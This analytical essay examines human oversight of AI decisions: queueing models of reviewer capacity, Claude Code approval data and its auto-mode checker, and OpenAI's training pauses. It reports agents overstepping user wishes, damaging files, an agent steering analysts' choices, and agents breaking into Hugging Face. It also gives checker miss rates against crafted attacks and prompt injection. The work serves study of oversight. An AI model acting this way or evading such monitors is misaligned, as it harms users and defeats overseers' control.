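The simulated organization moderates online content. Ten cases arrive every minute, and five reviewers can each handle 1.2 a minute, or 6 in total (the paper gives 7.5). The machine is in its bad regime 20% of the time, in spells that last five minutes on average. Each case in the queue adds a penalty of 0.5 for every minute it waits.

| Policy | Average total cost | Average queue | Severe error rate |
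|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed boundary | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| A boundary that responds to the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| A boundary that responds to the queue and the regime | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Wang and Rachev report that the last policy costs 55% less than the fixed boundary. Nearly all of that reduction already appears in the second row, whose policy ignores the regime.

However, the fixed boundary looks badly chosen. An average queue of 0.22 implies about 0.26 reviews a minute, so people reviewed fewer than 3% of cases. By the paper's formulas, a fixed rule of reviewing every case that scores above 0.3 would send 42% of cases to people and cost about 23 a minute: 12.5 for errors, 8.4 for review fees and 2.2 for delays. If the reported costs are also per minute, as they seem to be, this rule costs less than the supposedly optimal policy.

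That shouldn't be possible, since the optimal policy could have used the same rule. Either the simulation contains an error, or the policy minimized something other than average cost, perhaps because the method gives less weight to later costs. The table therefore doesn't show that reacting to the queue halves costs. The comparison between the two flexible policies gives a more modest result that is easier to believe. Knowing the regime lowered costs by 3.5% and severe errors by 45%.

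Even that may be optimistic, because the model gives the policy in the last row immediate information when the machine becomes less reliable, and assumes that reviewers never tire or make mistakes.

### When reviewers can't catch up

No choice of boundary helps if there are simply too few reviewers. Suppose an organization sets a limit on the expected loss from cases that the machine decides alone. In each regime, this limit fixes the smallest number of cases that people have to review. Wang and Rachev prove that the organization can respect the limit and keep the queue under control if

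average number of required reviews per hour < review capacity

where the average takes account of how much time the machine spends in each regime. If the average is higher than capacity, either the queue grows forever or the organization breaks its own limit.

Suppose an organization handles 600 cases an hour. People must review 5% of them in normal conditions (30 an hour) and 40% in a disruption (240 an hour). Disruptions take up 10% of the time, so people must review an average of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 240 = 51 cases an hour. A team that can review 60 an hour is therefore large enough in the long run.

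During a disruption, though, the queue grows by 180 cases an hour, so 900 cases are waiting after five hours. When conditions return to normal, the team needs 30 reviews an hour for new cases and has 30 left for the backlog. Clearing the backlog takes another 30 hours. If reviewers take cases in order, one that arrives at the end of the disruption waits 15 hours.

| Review capacity per hour | Cases waiting after five hours | Further hours to clear them | Longest wait |
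|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 940 | 43 | 18 hours |
| 60 | 900 | 30 | 15 hours |
| 80 | 800 | 16 | 10 hours |
| 120 | 600 | 7 | 5 hours |
| 240 | 0 | 0 | None |

If every disruption lasts five hours, with 45 normal hours in between, a team that can do 60 reviews an hour has a backlog for 35 hours out of every 50. A team that could do only 50 an hour would never catch up, because each cycle would add 50 cases to its backlog. To avoid any backlog, the organization would need capacity for 240 reviews an hour, seven-eighths of which would be idle in normal conditions.

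The capacity condition also doesn't account for how long disruptions last. If they lasted 50 hours instead of five, and came a tenth as often, the average requirement would still be 51. But 9,000 cases would be waiting at the end of each disruption, and the team would need 300 hours to clear them. An organization that plans only for the average could therefore meet the condition and still leave people waiting for days.

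A mortgage application can wait 15 hours in a backlog, but a card payment can't. If cases can't wait, the organization has two other choices during the disruption. It can review only the 60 riskiest cases an hour and let the machine decide the other 180 that should have had a review, or 900 over five hours. Or it can stay within both its limit and its capacity by accepting only 150 cases an hour and turning away the other 450. Stock exchanges do something similar when they halt trading, but a hospital can't turn away three-quarters of its patients.

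On-call reviewers would be another solution. If one person can review 12 cases an hour, a team of five can review 60, and the organization needs 15 more reviewers to avoid a backlog in a disruption. The on-call reviewers would have to be available within minutes and good at the work, which requires practice they wouldn't get in normal conditions.

### Why accountability moves later than the work

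In Wang and Rachev's capacity condition, the organization chooses its own limit on losses. In practice, the limit often depends on who has to answer for errors. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that a task can move to an AI agent well before accountability for the result does.

They mainly examine which company does what when an AI agent can assemble a piece of work from several suppliers. The agent makes it cheap to find a supplier, send it the work and combine the results. But accountability can be transferred along with the work only if the output is also cheap to check and the law, professional rules or a contract allow the transfer.

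Copying data from standard documents meets both conditions, because a customer can compare the data with the documents and the supplier can guarantee its accuracy. An audit meets neither condition. An AI can find invoices, compare contracts and flag odd transactions, but an auditor still has to judge the evidence and sign the conclusion. People and machines share other jobs too. An agent can draft a legal argument, but a lawyer remains responsible for what goes to court. An outside system can score a supplier's risk, while a manager or committee at the customer approves the supplier.

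Both conditions can change. Checking takes less effort as tools improve, and certification, insurance and new regulations can make responsibility easier to transfer. Hydari and Muzaffar expect better tools to change the work first, because a company can start using an agent as soon as it performs well enough. Transferring responsibility takes longer because insurers, courts, regulators and professional bodies have to act first.

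Their example is robo-advisers, which recommend investments by algorithm. The firms behind them operated under the existing rules for registered investment advisers, and in 2017 SEC staff explained what those rules meant for disclosure, questions to clients and oversight of the algorithms. This shows that software can take over the work while a registered firm remains accountable, but not that accountability moves later, since it never left the firm. California's driverless cars are a closer fit, because they were on the roads before police could send notices of traffic violations to manufacturers.

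#### How accountability moves back

Hydari and Muzaffar expect a retreat from automation to start with accountability. After a serious failure, customers and regulators demand records, human review and approval by a named person, but the organization may keep using the same machine to do the work.

The history of finance partly supports this. After the mortgage crisis, US lenders again had to verify borrowers' income, and after the flash crash, brokers' chief executives had to certify trading controls, while software kept assessing loans and trading. But in an emergency, people often stop the machine first, as the NYSE did when it restricted computerized index arbitrage the day after the 1987 crash. The predicted order seems to fit lasting reforms better than the first response to a failure.

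A retreat can also happen gradually, without any single major failure. When employees tell an agent in ordinary language which insurance claims to escalate or how to rank suppliers, they are writing company policy. But these instructions may have no owner, no record of changes and no tests, and they may contradict the official rules. Hydari and Muzaffar call the work of eventually finding and fixing the instructions "rule debt". As this work builds up, a company that remains accountable for the decisions has more reason to bring them back under formal control.

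Agents make this harder because they may take different steps each time they get the same request. A reviewer who sees only the final answer can't tell which tools the agent used or which rules it followed, so the company has to record those steps as well.

Hydari and Muzaffar's argument is theoretical, and they describe their cases as illustrations, not tests. They also don't estimate how long accountability lags behind the work. The lag matters for review capacity because stricter accountability usually means more reviews. Suppose that after a bad disruption, a regulator requires the organization with 600 cases an hour to review 10% of them in normal conditions instead of 5%. Normal conditions would then take up all 60 reviews the team can do in an hour, and the average requirement would rise from 51 reviews an hour to 78. The team would never clear its backlog, even if the machine were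 as reliable as before.

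## How people review AI decisions in practice, 2025–2026

Wang and Rachev's model assumes that reviewers never tire or make mistakes. Coding agents now provide data on how real reviewers behave, because they can record each action that a user approves, rejects or interrupts. Much of this data comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, one of these agents, and benefits commercially if people believe it is safe to review less.

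Claude Code edits files and runs commands (typed instructions to the computer, such as one that deletes a folder). Until August 2026, it normally needed the user's approval before doing either. Users could turn off this requirement, so each could choose which actions to review.

### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. A "turn" here is the stretch of work between when the agent starts and when it stops.

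| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved all actions automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but more interruptions per turn don't necessarily mean closer attention. If a new user's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 30, the rates in the table mean that the new user interrupts once every 200 actions and the experienced user once every 333. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener on automation from the start. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too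 much.

Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Ide and Talamàs assume in their model that an agent always detects when it is stuck. Claude Code seems to detect this some of the time, though Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

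Businesses also build their own agents on Anthropic's models. People seemed to be involved in 87% of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks carry more risk, this pattern is the opposite of what the basic review rule recommends. But complex tasks also have more steps, which makes approving each one less practical. Anthropic used its own AI to classify the actions and found that the AI tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true shares are probably lower.

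### Why autonomy grew smoothly

Half of the agent's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The increase was smooth, even though Anthropic released new models over this period. Anthropic reasons that turn length would have jumped with each release if capability alone determined how long people let the agent work. The company suggests that users were gradually building trust and trying more ambitious tasks while the product improved. It also concludes that the models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

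A smooth total doesn't show that any individual changed gradually, even though slowly growing trust would fit the experiments of the 1990s. If ten of 1,000 users switched each day from checking everything to checking nothing, the share who check nothing would rise smoothly by one percentage point a day, although each user changed suddenly. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day average, which would blur a small jump.

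People may still have intervened less because a more capable agent left less to correct. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Autonomy also decreased at times. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays to more tightly defined work.

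### Automatic checking becomes the default

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in "auto mode" from August 14 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a second AI model, the checker, reviews risky actions in the user's place.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains how it works:

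1. Reading files and editing files within the project need no check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits later.
2. For most other actions, the checker makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs on the side of blocking.
3. If the quick judgment is to block, the checker reasons about the action more carefully and makes a final decision.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue.
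5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

At first, manual approval remained the default for large companies on the Enterprise plan and for customers who reached Claude Code through Anthropic's developer interface or cloud providers. People who had already set their own default kept it. In October, Anthropic said it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps. By early December, the latest version of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. That documentation still recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

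#### The test with 1,053 people

To justify the change, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the test was about. Anthropic gave the same commands to the checker. Its published totals imply the following breakdown:

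| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the checker caught 89%. Using both would have caught only six of the 116 commands that the checker missed. If the testers had caught those at the same rate as the other dangerous commands, they would have caught about 17. The checker's misses therefore seem to have been harder for people too, which is the problem of overlap that Amin and colleagues describe.

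People also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Suppose that checking a request takes five seconds, or about 10 cents of a developer's time, and that a dangerous command does $1,000 of damage. For a developer who catches every dangerous command, checking is worthwhile if more than one command in 10,000 is dangerous. That threshold rises to about one in 1,400 for a developer who catches 13.6% of them, and to one in 500 for a developer who catches 5%.

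The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Someone whose own customer database is at risk would probably look more closely, so 13.6% may be too low for such cases. The test also did not measure how many harmless commands the checker blocked, and a checker could catch most dangerous commands by blocking many harmless ones. In the March evaluation, though, an earlier version of the checker blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

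The March evaluation also included 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The checker missed 17% of them (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%). Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

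Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

#### How much review the change replaced

Users approved 97% of requests for permission in Claude Code. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one command in 1,000 were dangerous. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting a task. That rate is more informative because they evidently read the plans, even if they rejected many as a matter of taste.

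Many users had already given up manual approval by the summer of 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point used that setting or told the agent to stop asking about commands. For these users, auto mode added a check. The formal rule had required human approval by default, but users relied on the agent much more than that rule implied.

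### What independent researchers found

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code later may not reveal the damage.

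Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others. Perhaps heavier users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the result gives little reason to think warnings alone make people careful. The survey also found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between kinds of task. Under the basic review rule, the task should matter a great deal, because it affects how much harm an error can do. The developers were volunteers reporting on themselves, and Wu and colleagues did not try to make the sample representative.

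*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the request did not explain what the command would do (some reports involved both). For instance, a user who approves a request to run a short program approves whatever the program contains. The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it did no harm.

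*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve an agent's actions repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A company whose tools treat each approval as a sign of growing trust might then give the agent more freedom just when its reviewers have stopped paying attention.

The software developer Simon Willison accepted that constant requests for approval don't make people safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he pointed out that the checker would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

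In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with every permission check switched off, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. Apollo Research, also commissioned by Anthropic, built attacks to defeat auto mode's checker. The checker missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

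The independent studies support the claim that people often approve actions without reading them. None of these studies repeated the comparison between people and the checker, so the 13.6% and 89% figures still come only from the company's own test.

### The fact-checking experiment

Some reviewers have to combine an AI's opinion with their own evidence, rather than just approve or stop an agent's command. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) by paying people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a better chance of winning a $20 lottery if their estimates were accurate.

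The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. The researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's estimate in front of them. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but the people and the AI were not always right about the same statements.

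- When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than a coin toss.
- When the AI rated a statement less than 33% or more than 69% likely to be true, people did worse than if they had simply followed it.
- When the AI was certain that a statement was true, people spent about 40% less time on it than when the AI was unsure.

People therefore worked less when the AI was confident but still overruled it too often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own evidence. They estimate that people's accuracy would have risen by 1.7 percentage points if they had given their own evidence its proper weight, but by only 0.1 if they had done so for the AI's estimate. Douer and Meyer found similar overconfidence among students. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, professional radiologists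 judged their own evidence about right but gave the AI too little weight.

The second stage tested five ways of dividing the work on new participants.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three simplified signals from the AI | 72.5% |
| The AI, on every statement (for comparison) | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
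| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave the rest to people. Showing people the AI's estimates on those remaining cases made almost no difference, because uncertain estimates add little information. Seeing the estimates also reduced people's effort by about 10% overall, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts, but this had little effect on accuracy. In this experiment, people with more information never did worse than people with less, so there was no reason to hide the AI's estimates to keep people alert.

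#### What happens with a better AI

An August 2026 revision of the paper estimates how the best division would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using web search.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Best share of cases to leave to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain from involving people, in percentage points | 2.3 | 0.4 |

The benefit of human review falls faster than the amount of review. To get one more case right than the AI would, people would have to decide about 20 cases with GPT-4o and about 35 with the newer model. These estimates ignore the cost of review. If a wrong answer cost less than 35 times as much as a review, the newer model should on average decide those cases alone. Letting people make every decision with the newer model's help would lower accuracy to 83%.

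No one tested the newer model with participants, so the estimates assume that people would respond to its opinions as they did to GPT-4o's. Some of the newer model's apparent errors may not be errors, since 12 of the 20 that the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

The policy also depends on knowing how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can update these estimates from new records if conditions change slowly. If conditions changed suddenly, there would be no time to update them, and the AI would keep deciding cases alone after its confidence had become a poor guide to its accuracy.

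#### When the agent makes the argument

Data analysts in another experiment had the opposite problem to the fact-checkers. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes a study in which 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farm advisory program. For each of four choices of method, the researchers randomly picked one of two reasonable options and told the agent to favor it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Of those who had already stated a preference, 60% changed it when the agent argued for the other option.

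Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and it saved effort. Unlike the fact-checkers, who saw only a number, the analysts heard arguments from an agent that was also doing the work. About half of the analysts who answered a questionnaire afterward thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. If people can't tell how much an agent has influenced them, their signing a decision is weak evidence that they reviewed it.

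### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems get worse the longer people supervise agents. Supervisors have to pursue their own goals while also checking for safety, and the agent's plans, tool use and reasoning appear faster than anyone can read. Supervisors tire and start to approve out of habit. Over months, they also lose practice at the underlying work, as the models of skill erosion assume, which makes them worse at spotting errors.

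Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an AI did well. Suppose users approve 90% of the plans from a version of an agent that points out the risks, and 97% from a version that glosses over them. Training on approvals would favor the second version, even if it did more harm. Its smoother summaries would then make users less watchful, so their approvals would become an even worse measure of how well the AI did.

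Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits the claim about fatigue, but it happened within a session, and a night's sleep might reverse it. The test did not measure lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility and did not observe it. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, arguing that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent needs supervision as it acts. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced Claude Code users did change how they supervised the agent, though nobody has shown that they caught more errors as a result.

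They suggest remedies for both developers and employers:

- Ask people to record their own view before they see the agent's.
- Group related actions so that people review a complete piece of work.
- Plant known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention, and give them a break or retraining if they miss too many.
- Rotate reviewers, and have them regularly do the work without AI.
- Don't let the person who benefits from an approval be the one who gives it.

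Planting errors is the easiest remedy to justify, because it measures reviewers' catch rate, which every version of the review rule depends on. Grouping actions for review has some support, since Claude Code's users pushed back on plans far more often than on single actions. Other remedies require time that reviewers may not have. Inc. Russia reports that in Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce, agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to reply. By the study's estimate, even a nontechnical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

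### OpenAI pauses training and adds reviews

While Anthropic was letting a machine approve individual actions, OpenAI was giving people more control over whether its models could run at all. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it immediately paused its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume.

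In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In this form of training, models learn from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

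Software still does most of the monitoring. It continuously inspects the models' activity and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing that the monitored activity needs. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports.

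The rule makes stopping the default when people are unsure. It also helps keep reviewers from being overloaded, because an unresolved alert stops the work instead of joining a queue while the model keeps running. But a run could continue for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble, and Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. OpenAI therefore also isolates its models from the internet to limit what they can do before anyone reacts.

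Some of the new checks stayed in place after the pauses ended. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI said that these requirements slowed its releases and that it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

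This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how often a review changes a decision. People did regain a larger role in a few large decisions about training and release, but nobody went back to approving each of a model's actions by hand.

### Europe postpones its oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending. Mitchell and colleagues summarize the requirement as follows: the people overseeing a system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, and override or reverse its decisions. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

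The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it also lets them settle into arrangements that may not meet the standard. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do what they require. The testers in Anthropic's study had full authority to stop every dangerous command but stopped fewer than one in seven.

Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require people to approve every action. The company would benefit if regulators agreed, but its reasoning is sound if somebody checks that the monitoring works. Regulators could require companies to plant errors in their systems' output and report how many their reviewers catch.
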